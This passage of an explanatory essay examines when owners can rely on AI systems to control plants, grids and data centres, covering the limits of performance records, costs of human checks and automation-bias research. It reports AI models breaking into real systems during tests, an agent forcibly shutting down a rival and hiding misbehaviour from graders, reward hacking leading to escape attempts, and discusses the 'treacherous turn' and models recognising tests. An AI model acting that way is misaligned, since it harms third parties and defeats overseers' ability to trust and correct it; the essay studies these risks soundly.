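Support is highest for jobs in which a person still acts on the result. Support for letting AI control equipment fell from 35 to 31 per cent, which could be chance with samples of this size, but there is no sign that support for direct control is growing quickly. The question was also hypothetical and did not specify a type of AI. Donnellan and colleagues think some operators are judging specialist tools by what they have read about consumer chatbots, and expect opinions to shift as people use the tools themselves.

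Smolaks (2025), in *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls*, called cooling control one of AI's most promising uses in data centres but noted that it had little support. Common objections include losing control, not seeing how the system decides, having nobody accountable for the outcome, and staff failing to learn the job. Smolaks expected operators to favour advisory tools in the short term. He thought advice saves less energy than full control but helps operators build confidence in the system's decisions. Google took roughly this route.

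Operators also have trouble learning from each other. Donnellan and colleagues found that the few companies with specialist AI keep their results private for fear of giving away a competitive advantage. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) reports that Google's 40 per cent saving from 2016 is still the industry's best-known benchmark, and warns that published savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site can achieve.

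Electric utilities sound at least as careful. At a 2026 industry conference covered in T&D World's *Utility Leaders Say Trust, Integration and Human Oversight Will Determine AI Adoption*, managers from three American utilities discussed using AI to inspect power lines and other equipment. They wanted people to validate the AI's findings, and they wanted an explanation of each suspected defect before sending out a crew. Erin Henley of Duquesne Light put "repeatability over accuracy" because consistent results give field staff confidence. But staff could also become confident in a system that makes the same mistake every time. Southern Company expects Georgia to add roughly as much demand over the next several years as it built up in about a century, which will make careful inspection harder to sustain.

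ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, uses machine learning mainly to forecast and to look for errors. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) attributes slow adoption partly to the difficulty of interpreting the results, and describes future systems as support for its operators' decisions. One tool under development looks for faulty prices. Most of these come from wrong inputs to the program that dispatches power plants, and some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. The tool would use machine learning to help people check a program whose output is already binding.

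Industrial networks carry data and commands between a factory's machines, and one bad change to them can also stop production. Timo Lindfors, who runs the network business at the IT company Advania, told the Finnish technology outlet ETN that he knew of no industrial site in Finland where AI changes the network without human approval. Customers want to know what the AI proposes to do, why, and what could go wrong. Lindfors also wants the AI to have a plan for undoing each change. He expects companies to start with tasks whose effects they can contain and to loosen the limits as those tasks go well.

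The same expectation appears in plans for offshore oil. Gerhard Koch of Siemens Energy, which sells control systems, wrote in POWER that operators must keep final authority and that fully autonomous operation remains a long-term vision. His example is Yggdrasil, a Norwegian project whose three platforms should start production in 2027. Two will normally have no one on board, and the owner, Aker BP, eventually wants to start them up with a single button. Operators in Stavanger will be able to overrule the system, but they will depend on remote instruments to judge when to do so.

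Much of the present caution comes from a lack of experience. Lindfors and Koch both describe restrictions that good results would remove.

### When checking pays

A simple model shows why an owner might stop checking a system that works well. Suppose a plan is sound with probability p, and carrying out a bad plan costs L. A check costs c and catches a bad plan with probability d. Assume also that checks never reject a sound plan and that a rejected plan is worth nothing.

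Without a check, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. With one, the owner pays c and still suffers from any bad plan the check misses, for an expected total of c + (1 − p)(1 − d)L. The second amount is smaller when

(1 − p)dL > c.

The left-hand side is the loss that a check prevents on average. The results below assume that a check costs $10,000 and catches half of all bad plans.

| Chance the plan is sound | Cost of a bad plan | Average loss prevented | Does a $10,000 check pay? |
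|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $10 million | $50,000 | Yes |
| 0.999 | $10 million | $5,000 | No |
| 0.999 | $10 billion | $5 million | Yes |

With $10 million at stake, the check is worth its cost as long as at least one plan in 500 is bad. With $10 billion at stake, that threshold falls to one in 500,000.

A detection rate of one half is an illustration, but a plausible one. Schweidtmann's automatic checks on the ammonia plant would have caught a third of the planted faults, or three-quarters if an engineer had followed up the vaguer warnings.

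False alarms would make checking less attractive. If a check also rejected 1 per cent of sound plans, each worth $1 million, this would add nearly $10,000 to the average cost of a check, roughly doubling it.

Good results make checks look wasteful because most checks find nothing. If 999 plans in 1,000 are sound and a check catches half of the bad ones, staff find one bad plan for every 2,000 they check, at a cost of $20 million. The checks are worth that cost if the bad plan would lose $10 billion, but not if it would lose $10 million. In both cases, 1,999 of the 2,000 checks find nothing, so a manager who judges checks by how often they find something would cut them even when they are worth the money.

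Owners can also check a system less even as they give it decisions with higher stakes. An owner might learn to trust a system on cooling settings, where most mistakes waste a little energy, and then ask it to plan a whole plant. A bad plan could do a thousand times as much damage as a bad cooling setting. The owner's estimate of p would still come from the smaller decisions, and even a long run of successes is weak evidence about rare failures.

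Operators are likely to drop expensive checks first. If an operator spent $10 worth of time on each of the 288 daily decisions in a data centre, the checks would cost more than $1 million a year. Google's control system instead compares each action with written limits, which costs almost nothing per decision and makes sense for cooling. But this catches only the problems somebody thought to write down, and the building managers who worked with Luo and colleagues had found it difficult to write them down. Dropping human review therefore removes the chance for a person to look at a new situation and see that something is wrong.

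The model also assumes that bad plans are accidents. A misaligned system might produce plans whose faults the usual check tends to miss. In that case d would be close to zero for the plans that matter most, and more checks of the same kind would do little good.

### Who pays for the check

Whoever pays to check a plan may not bear the full loss if it fails. Suppose a bad plan would do $10 billion of damage, but the company that owns the plant would lose only the $10 million it has invested, because its liability is limited and most of the damage would fall on other people. If one plan in 1,000 is bad and a $10,000 check catches half of the bad ones, the check prevents an average loss of $5 million overall but only $5,000 for the company, so the company would save money on average by skipping it.

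The same mismatch can occur inside a company. Google's operators did the work of vetting and carrying out the recommendations, while Google got the savings on electricity. The operators had good reason to want less of that work, however valuable their checks were to the company. An engineer reviewing the ammonia plant is in a similar position if a late approval would hurt their career and a faulty relief valve would mostly hurt people living nearby.

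Insurance and liability law can make the owner bear more of the loss. For example, an insurer might refuse to cover the plant without an engineer's review, and the owner would have to pay for the review no matter how good the AI's results had been. But this works only up to the amount the owner and the insurer can pay, and a large enough disaster could cost more than that.

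## What a performance record can prove

Whether the AI's plans are worth checking depends on how likely they are to be sound. Owners mostly estimate this from the system's performance record, which consists of its past outputs and their measured results. A long record without failures is evidence, but it supports a narrower conclusion than people tend to draw.

### The rule of three

Suppose a controller fails on each decision with probability q, and the decisions are independent of each other. The chance of n decisions in a row without a failure is

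(1 − q)ⁿ.

The higher q is, the less likely a long clean run becomes. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, statisticians usually look for the value of q at which such a run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is very close to −q, so

q ≈ 3/n.

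Under the rule of three, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n after n independent trials without a failure.

A controller that acts every five minutes, as Google's cooling system did, makes 105,120 decisions in a year. If none of them fails, the bound on its failure rate is about 0.0029 per cent per decision. A controller with that failure rate would still fail about three times in the next year.

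The bound is pessimistic, so a middling estimate is also useful. Someone who starts out treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and then sees n successes and no failures, should put the chance of n more successes in a row at (n + 1)/(2n + 1). This is always more than a half, but only slightly more when n is large. A long record without failures, whether it covers a year or a decade, therefore gives roughly even odds of another equally long run without one.

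A performance record can provide enough evidence for cooling decisions. An owner who wants to show that fewer than one decision in 1,000 fails needs 3,000 in a row without a failure, which takes ten and a half days. Large plans are much harder to prove reliable this way. With $10 billion at stake, an owner could justify skipping the $10,000 check only if fewer than one plan in 500,000 were bad. Showing that from the record alone would take 1.5 million plans without a bad one, and nobody will build that many ammonia plants. A record of 20 plants that all worked would rule out only failure rates above about 14 per cent.

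### Why the real bound is weaker

The calculation treats every decision as independent, but the weather, the computing load and the sensors barely change in five minutes. On a mild day, 288 good decisions are closer to one test than to 288. If each day counts as one test, a year without a failure gives an upper bound of 0.8 per cent on the failure rate, which is nearly 300 times weaker. That allows about three bad days in the next year, and every decision on a bad day could be wrong. A year may include only one test, or none, for a fault that appears only in a severe heatwave.

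An owner can collect trials faster by running the same controller at many sites, which also tests it in different weather and with different equipment. But all the sites run the same software, so a situation that makes one copy fail may well make the others fail too.

A record also leaves out failures that nobody notices, so the ammonia plant's faulty relief valve would count as a success every day until an emergency. And the record covers only the version of the system that produced it. After an update, the owner has to assume that the new version resembles the old one in the ways that matter, and the old record can't establish that.

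### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers ran into these limits long before today's AI. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a typical requirement for life-critical systems, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A program that meets this requirement fails on average once in about 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait an average of more than a million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

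A trend of improvement is a good reason to expect fewer ordinary mistakes, but it is weak evidence about very rare ones. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first repair and on less than 0.08 per cent after its sixth. They fitted a curve to these results and extended it to the reliability they needed, for a program taking ten inputs a second. Testers would have to find and remove 23 bugs, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. The Google operator who praised AI for getting better over time was describing the same kind of trend.

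Engineers have also tried having separate teams write several versions of a program, which then vote on each answer. If three versions each independently fail once in a million runs, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli could find no way to show that the failures are independent. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who gave a million inputs to 27 versions of a program and found far more shared failures than independence predicts. If the versions are very reliable, testers could watch for a century without seeing a shared failure and still be wrong to assume that such failures are negligible.

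Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise concluded that only "relatively modest" reliability can be claimed with scientific justification. Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) was more hopeful. It argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard instead.

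Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that act rarely and that people can test quickly. If a program takes one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, testers could show even the one-in-a-billion figure in about 16 days. An AI that plans chemical plants also acts rarely, and its designs are cheap. Schweidtmann spent $224 in model fees on one ammonia plant, and at that price 3,000 designs would cost about $670,000. If all of them were good, the rule of three would put the rate of bad designs below one in 1,000. The obstacle is that someone has to judge whether each design is sound.

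### Three explanations for a clean record

The comparison so far has been between a sound system and one that makes mistakes at some fixed rate. Another possibility is a conditional system, meaning one that behaves well only while it would gain nothing by misbehaving. This might be because people would notice and correct it, or because it does not yet have the means to benefit.

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two explanations by the ratio of how probable the evidence is under each. A sound system produces 500 successes in a row with near certainty. A system that fails on 1 per cent of decisions does so with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 in 150, so 500 successes cut the odds of incompetence, relative to soundness, by a factor of about 150. But a conditional system, which fails only when it has something to gain, would also have produced 500 successes if none of those decisions gave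 it anything to gain. The ratio is then 1, so the record doesn't change the odds between a conditional system and a sound one.

The starting percentages below are invented to show the effect.

| Explanation | Before | Chance of 500 successes | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 50% | 1 | 83% |
| Incompetent, failing 1% of the time | 40% | 0.0066 | 0.4% |
| Conditional | 10% | 1 | 17% |

The owner is right to be much more confident that the system is sound. But the probability that it is conditional has also risen, from 10 to 17 per cent, because the record has all but ruled out incompetence. Soundness was five times as likely as conditional behaviour before the record and still is, and another million successes of the same kind would not change that ratio.

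### Bostrom's treacherous turn

The best-known version of this argument is the "treacherous turn" in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom imagined decades in which AI systems drive vehicles and do other practical work. Early systems cause accidents, which investigators trace to the systems' limited intelligence, and smarter versions cause fewer. People conclude from plenty of data that smarter AI is safer. Developers then test a far more capable system in a closed environment, see it cooperate, and release it.

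Bostrom objected that a sufficiently intelligent system with harmful aims would cooperate in the test too, since cooperating is how it gets released. The people in his story are careful and their data are accurate, but they use how often weaker systems blunder to judge a stronger system's aims.

The turn doesn't require deception. Bostrom also described an AI that aims to please its sponsor. While it is weak, it can best do this by working well. Once it can, it puts electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. Its aim never changes, so no inspection of its earlier conduct would have caught it lying.

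Critics reply that real systems are imperfect and would reveal their misbehaviour earlier. A system that is just learning when it could benefit from misbehaving would often misjudge the moment, so people would see clumsy attempts well before a competent one. The messier breakdown that Christiano thought likely would be consistent with this reply.

The reply changes the calculation because we can no longer expect a perfect record from a conditional system that sometimes slips. If it slipped on 1 per cent of decisions and people noticed every slip, 500 decisions with no noticed slip would cut the odds that the system is conditional by the same factor of 150. If people noticed only one slip in ten, the factor would be about 1.6. The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on whether people can notice slips.

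### Early signs in 2025 and 2026

AI systems have misbehaved clumsily many times in the past two years. In the summer of 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real third-party computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been wrongly told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic's early analysis pointed to faults in the test setup, recklessness, and a tendency to explain away evidence that contradicted the model's first assumption. A system that was behaving well only until it had a good opportunity to misbehave would be very unlikely to act this way.

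An article in the Japanese trade publication ITmedia, *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, describes an experiment in which several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources and ratings. Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, forcibly shut down a rival agent. The article also describes attempts to hide bad behaviour from graders. Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low".

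Anthropic has also found one way such tendencies can arise. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* reports that more than 10 per cent of the company's training environments had problems such as broken tasks or openings for reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed reward hacking. In simulations, the model then tried to escape its confinement, attack outside infrastructure and rewrite its own reward function. Before that training, it did nothing comparable. This supports the critics, since the researchers could see the problem and trace it to a cause.

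The break-ins also show that a warning sign can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a fourth, from January. The company found that one only in August, while assembling material for METR. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no other cases as serious. For about seven months the record looked cleaner than it was, even though the evidence was in Anthropic's own logs and the model had made no great effort to hide it.

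More careful misbehaviour would be harder to find. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) warned that some misaligned reasoning might not show up in evaluations. Models may also recognise that they are being tested, and a conditional system that did so would behave well in the test. When developers see signs of misbehaviour, they train against them. The next model's record improves equally whether that training makes the model safer by removing the cause or only teaches it what people notice.

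On balance, the evidence supports the critics about the systems of 2025 and 2026, which misbehave crudely enough to get caught. It is much less reassuring about later systems, because the critics' reply depends on systems being bad at judging when misbehaviour would benefit them, and more capable systems should be better at this.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses a performance record as part of its case that the company's models are safe. It claims that experience with earlier models makes severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment unlikely in the new ones. The report also lists limits to this argument. Models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and relevant abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, which would make earlier experience a poor guide. Claude also reviewed the assessment, but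 a model whose good behaviour is conditional would have every reason to write the same review as a sound one.

METR assessed the misalignment section that October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

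Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing it.

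An assurance based on a system's limited capabilities is sound while those limits last, but it doesn't show what the system would do if it could do more. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR judged that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments, in which agents run without permission, but could not make them robust. While that remains true, going rogue brings no benefit, so a system whose cooperation is conditional has little reason to try.

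The assurance may not last long. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from AI systems automating AI research was low for the models of mid-July, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Evaluators also use performance records. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it based its confidence partly on several weeks of public use without a major incident. Nobody had yet found the January break-in, which involved an early version of the same model. That break-in happened in a test without the usual safeguards, so it does not contradict what METR observed about public use. But it does show that a performance record can omit incidents that nobody has found yet.

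### Evidence beyond the record

An owner can't tell from more successes of the same kind whether a system is sound or behaves well only under certain conditions. The owner needs to see it in situations where the two kinds of system would behave differently.

Testing an AI under varied conditions is the easiest way to reveal faults that ordinary operation would hide. Before an AI controls an ammonia plant, engineers can simulate failed sensors, power cuts and contradictory instructions, though these tests mainly expose incompetence. To find out whether the AI is conditional, meaning that it behaves well only when it has nothing to gain from misbehaving, testers have to give it an apparent chance to gain, such as an unmonitored account or a way to alter its own score. Suppose a conditional AI would take such a chance 30 per cent of the time. Passing ten independent tests would then cut the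 odds that the AI is conditional by a factor of about 35. If a conditional AI recognised nine tests in ten as tests and behaved well in those, the factor would drop to about 1.4.

Testers can measure how well their tests work by trying them on models with known faults, such as Anthropic's deliberately corrupted model. If an audit team that doesn't know which model is corrupted fails to identify it, then a clean result on another model is weak evidence that the other model is sound. A method that catches planted faults could still miss natural ones, but testers would at least know how often it catches the planted ones.

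Researchers can also inspect a neural network's calculations, even when its behaviour is perfect, and look for patterns of activity that appear when the model recognises a test or states something false. They can then suppress the pattern linked to recognising a test and see whether the model behaves worse. A sound model should behave much the same, so this experiment can distinguish between explanations that fit the same 500 good decisions. The methods are still imperfect, and a pattern found in one model may mean something else in another. For a particular plan, a proof or a second reviewer can provide evidence that does not depend on the system's motives.

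## How operators decide when to rely on a machine

Operators often have only a few minutes to decide whether to act on an AI's recommendation, with other work waiting. They rely on a rough memory of how the system has done so far and on their colleagues' opinions of it, and rarely calculate failure rates. Psychologists have studied these decisions for decades and have found that some people follow machines that give bad advice, while others abandon machines that do the job better than they can.

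### What operators go by

Much of the research builds on Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a review from the early 2000s. They argued that people form trust from three kinds of information. Performance is what the machine has done and how reliably. Process is how the machine works, so an operator may trust a controller because its method suits the situation. Purpose is what the designers built it to do. An operator with a new machine may have to rely on only a written description of its purpose.

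Lee and See could treat a machine's purpose as its designers' intention because the automation of the time had no aims of its own. A misaligned AI would have aims its designers did not intend, so their honest description of what they meant it to do would lead operators to trust it more than they should.

Trust and distrust also reinforce themselves. Operators who distrust a controller leave it switched off and see nothing that might change their minds, while those who trust it watch it less closely, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. A small difference in first impressions can therefore leave one operator running a pump automatically and another running it by hand. When operators notice a fault, its predictability matters at least as much as its size. In the experiments that Lee and See reviewed, a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large,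 constant error, which operators could learn to work around.

Operators' reliance on a machine depends on their workload as well as their trust in it. People whose only job was to monitor an automated system caught almost all its failures, but people who also had other tasks, including experienced pilots, were much worse at it. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, a 2025 study, found a similar effect. For each one-point rise in workload above their own average, participants were 1.75 times less likely to resolve conflicts that the automation had missed. Trust does not always make people careless, since participants were somewhat more likely to resolve these conflicts when they trusted the automation more than usual.

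People's confidence in their own knowledge also affects how much they rely on a machine. Lee and See describe drivers who lost more trust in a navigation aid when it made errors in a city they knew than when it made errors in an unfamiliar one. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, people using language models weigh how likely the model is to be right, how likely they are to be right themselves, and how serious a mistake would be. When they lack the time or attention to do this, they may accept the output without checking it.

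What others say about a machine also affects whether operators rely on it. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, false alarms made people respond more slowly to warnings, but a rumour that understated how often false alarms happened counteracted this. People also trust an engineer they have never met because institutions educate and regulate engineers, which is largely why the contractor at the ammonia plant installs the valve once the engineer has signed for it.

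### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Trust tells researchers little about whether people rely on a machine at the right moments. To measure that, they usually ask a person for an answer, show the AI's advice, and ask for a final answer. Two kinds of case are informative:

- The person was wrong at first and the AI was right. The share of these cases in which the person switches is the relative AI reliance.
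- The person was right at first and the AI was wrong. The share of these cases in which the person holds firm is the relative self-reliance.

In an invented set of 100 yes-or-no decisions, the operator and the AI are both right in 50 and both wrong in 10. The operator's first answer is wrong and the AI's is right in 24, and the reverse is true in 16. The operator alone would get 66 right and the AI alone 74. The table compares four ways of using the advice, assuming the operator never changes an answer the AI agrees with.

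| Operator | Switches when wrong and AI right | Holds firm when right and AI wrong | Final agreement with AI | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 20 of 24 (83%) | 11 of 16 (69%) | 85% | 81 |
| Unselective | 15 of 24 (63%) | 6 of 16 (38%) | 85% | 71 |
| Always follows | 24 of 24 (100%) | 0 of 16 (0%) | 100% | 74 |
| Never follows | 0 of 24 (0%) | 16 of 16 (100%) | 60% | 66 |

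The selective and unselective operators both end up agreeing with the AI 85 per cent of the time, so a manager who tracked only agreement could not tell them apart. But the selective operator gets ten more answers right than the unselective one and does better than the AI alone. The unselective operator switches to the AI's answer in five-eighths of disagreements, regardless of who is right, and would do better by always following the AI.

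These measures are hard to use outside an experiment. In a control room, the recommendation may be on the screen before the operator has formed a view, so there is no first answer to compare it with. Somebody also has to know the right answer, and for a new plant that may take years. The measures leave out the ten decisions in which the operator and the machine were both wrong, because there was no disagreement.

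### Following bad advice

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice despite having evidence against it, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the system did not prompt them. At the ammonia plant, an operator might raise the pressure because the dashboard recommends it, or ignore a strange noise because no alarm has sounded.

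*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) describes the best-known demonstration of people following a faulty machine, a staged fire experiment led by Paul Robinette, a research engineer at Georgia Tech. Each of 26 participants first interacted with a guide robot under normal conditions, and half of them saw it navigate badly. When the researchers set off fire alarms and released artificial smoke minutes later, all 26 followed the robot. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, Robinette said his team had expected some people to trust the robot as a guide, but not everyone. The sample was small, and some participants may have suspected that the fire wasn't real.

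*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used a harder task with higher imagined stakes. The researchers reminded participants in a simulated drone mission that mistakes could kill children. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to say which it had been. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

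When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58 per cent of the time in a first experiment with 135 people and 67 per cent in a second with 423. Their accuracy fell from 72 per cent before the advice to 54 per cent when the robot disagreed in the first experiment, and from 65 to 41 per cent in the second. A humanlike appearance made little difference, since people reversed their answer 65 per cent of the time even when a plain machine gave its verdict in a text box.

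The participants had a reason to switch, even if this looks like blind obedience. They were only about 55 per cent confident on average, and those who switched had started out less confident than those who didn't. In the second experiment, they also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Nobody told them which answers were right, so they could not discover that the robot was guessing. The participants' main mistake was to assume that the robot was competent, even though it had introduced itself as fallible.

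### Abandoning good advice

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people can also rely too little on an algorithm. Participants chose whether to tie their incentives to the future forecasts of an algorithm or of a person. Those who had watched the algorithm perform were less likely than others to choose it over a worse human forecaster, even if they had just seen it do better than the human. People lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

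*Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a 2025 paper, suggests that people expect automation to be perfect, so they give its errors too much weight and underestimate its reliability. Some caution is justified, though, because an aid that is less than about 70 to 75 per cent reliable may make people perform worse than they would without it.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, by Dietvorst and colleagues, reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. An AI's owner could therefore win operators over by letting them adjust the details of the AI's plans, whether or not the adjustments make the plans safer.

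Asking people to correct a machine's errors can instead lower their trust in it. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) had participants review a system that located objects in photographs. Those who redrew its boxes trusted it less and thought it less accurate than those who only marked its answers right or wrong. All the participants thought it got worse over time, although its accuracy never changed. Correcting the system did not reduce trust when the task was to adjust a list of words that indicated a text's topic, which is partly a matter of opinion. Tasks that draw attention to definite errors seem to lower trust more than tasks that let people adapt a system to their own preferences.

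Other psychologists have found a preference for machines, known as algorithm appreciation. In experiments published in 2019, people gave more weight to advice on numerical estimates if they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

The two preferences can coexist because algorithm aversion concerns people who have watched an algorithm make mistakes, while people who have seen no mistakes may well start out preferring it. The choice also depends on whether people have an alternative they trust. Dietvorst and colleagues gave participants the option of choosing a human forecaster, whereas participants in the drone simulation had only a memory they barely trusted. The staged fire is harder to explain, because half the participants had seen the robot fail and followed it anyway. Urgency is a plausible reason, since smoke and alarms leave little time to look for another guide, but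 no experiment here varied earlier mistakes, alternatives and urgency together.

If people stop relying on algorithms because they see them make mistakes, algorithm aversion gives little protection against a misaligned AI that works well until it has something to gain by misbehaving. Operators would be more likely to lose confidence in an honest AI that makes small mistakes they can see.

### People and AI together

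Owners often keep a person in charge of an AI's advice, hoping the two will do better together than either would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* by pooling 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of scores.

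The combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). This is the unselective operator's result in the table above. The outcome depended strongly on whether the person or the AI was better alone. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. With fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

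Most of those experiments came before today's language models, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction. But the loss reappeared in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), for which Vaccaro and colleagues had AI agents find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which had been in the earlier review. Combinations again beat people alone (g = 0.53) but fell short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI's performance alone. The review covers only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so it probably includes few tests of the strongest current models.

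*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial with 50 physicians. Those who could use a language model scored 76 per cent on diagnostic cases, and those without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

It is hard for even a sensible operator to improve on the decisions of a much more accurate machine. Suppose an AI is right on 99 per cent of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, an operator is right on 90 per cent, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 108 decisions, of which the AI will be right on 99 and the operator on 9. Without further evidence about a particular case, the odds are 11 to 1 that the AI is right when they disagree, so the operator does best by always switching to the AI's answer. That raises the operator's score from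 90 to 99 per cent, but the operator then catches none of the AI's ten mistakes.

Getting the most answers right is the wrong goal when some mistakes cost much more than others. If following a bad plan costs L and rejecting a good one costs c, holding firm in every disagreement is better than always switching when

9L > 99c,

or when L is more than 11 times c. A faulty relief valve could easily meet that condition. The operator would then be right to stop work over every disagreement, although 11 out of 12 stoppages would turn out to be unnecessary.

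Vaccaro and colleagues' averages are therefore good evidence for letting a better AI make routine decisions, but weak evidence about whether to keep a person who can stop a rare disaster. *AutoAnalysis* also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. That comparison is exploratory, but it suggests giving the operator a separate job, such as inspecting equipment the AI cannot see, instead of asking for a second opinion on every decision.

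### Whether explanations help

In most experiments, explaining an AI's advice makes people follow it more often, whether the advice is good or bad. An explanation should instead help an operator see when the AI's reasoning is bad.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 points with another. But the explanations did not help people tell right advice from wrong. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

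*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger downside. In the study, 57 people with some experience of AI reviewed 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. The AI was right about 14 and wrong about six. One group got no explanation, another had a dashboard of charts, and a third could question a chatbot that drew on the same evidence.

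| | No explanation | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final agreement with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Switched when wrong and AI right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Held firm when right and AI wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy, so a manager who measured only accuracy would call both a success. But the participants with the chatbot almost stopped resisting wrong advice. They scored 71 per cent, about the same as the 70 per cent they would have scored by accepting all the AI's verdicts. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers made it easier to accept the advice without checking the underlying data.

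The form of an explanation affects whether people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more likely to switch to correct advice than explanations that listed the features behind it. But they also made people less likely to keep their own answer when the advice was wrong, compared with no explanation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who made more use of the AI's explanations reported relying on the AI more, while people who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on it less. This is only a correlation, and sceptical people may look at more evidence.

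Reviews have found mixed results. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations in 2024, but in 2026 they found that people with an AI outperformed people working alone by more when the AI gave explanations. Both results are compatible with Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, because relying more on a better AI raises people's accuracy even if they catch fewer of its errors. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven reported that some intervention improved appropriate reliance, five reported that it made reliance worse, and six reported no clear effect.

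### How far the experiments apply to experts

Twenty of those 22 studies used novices. Plant operators know their equipment, are responsible for the results and work with the same system for years, so they might behave quite differently. The few experiments with experts have produced conflicting results.

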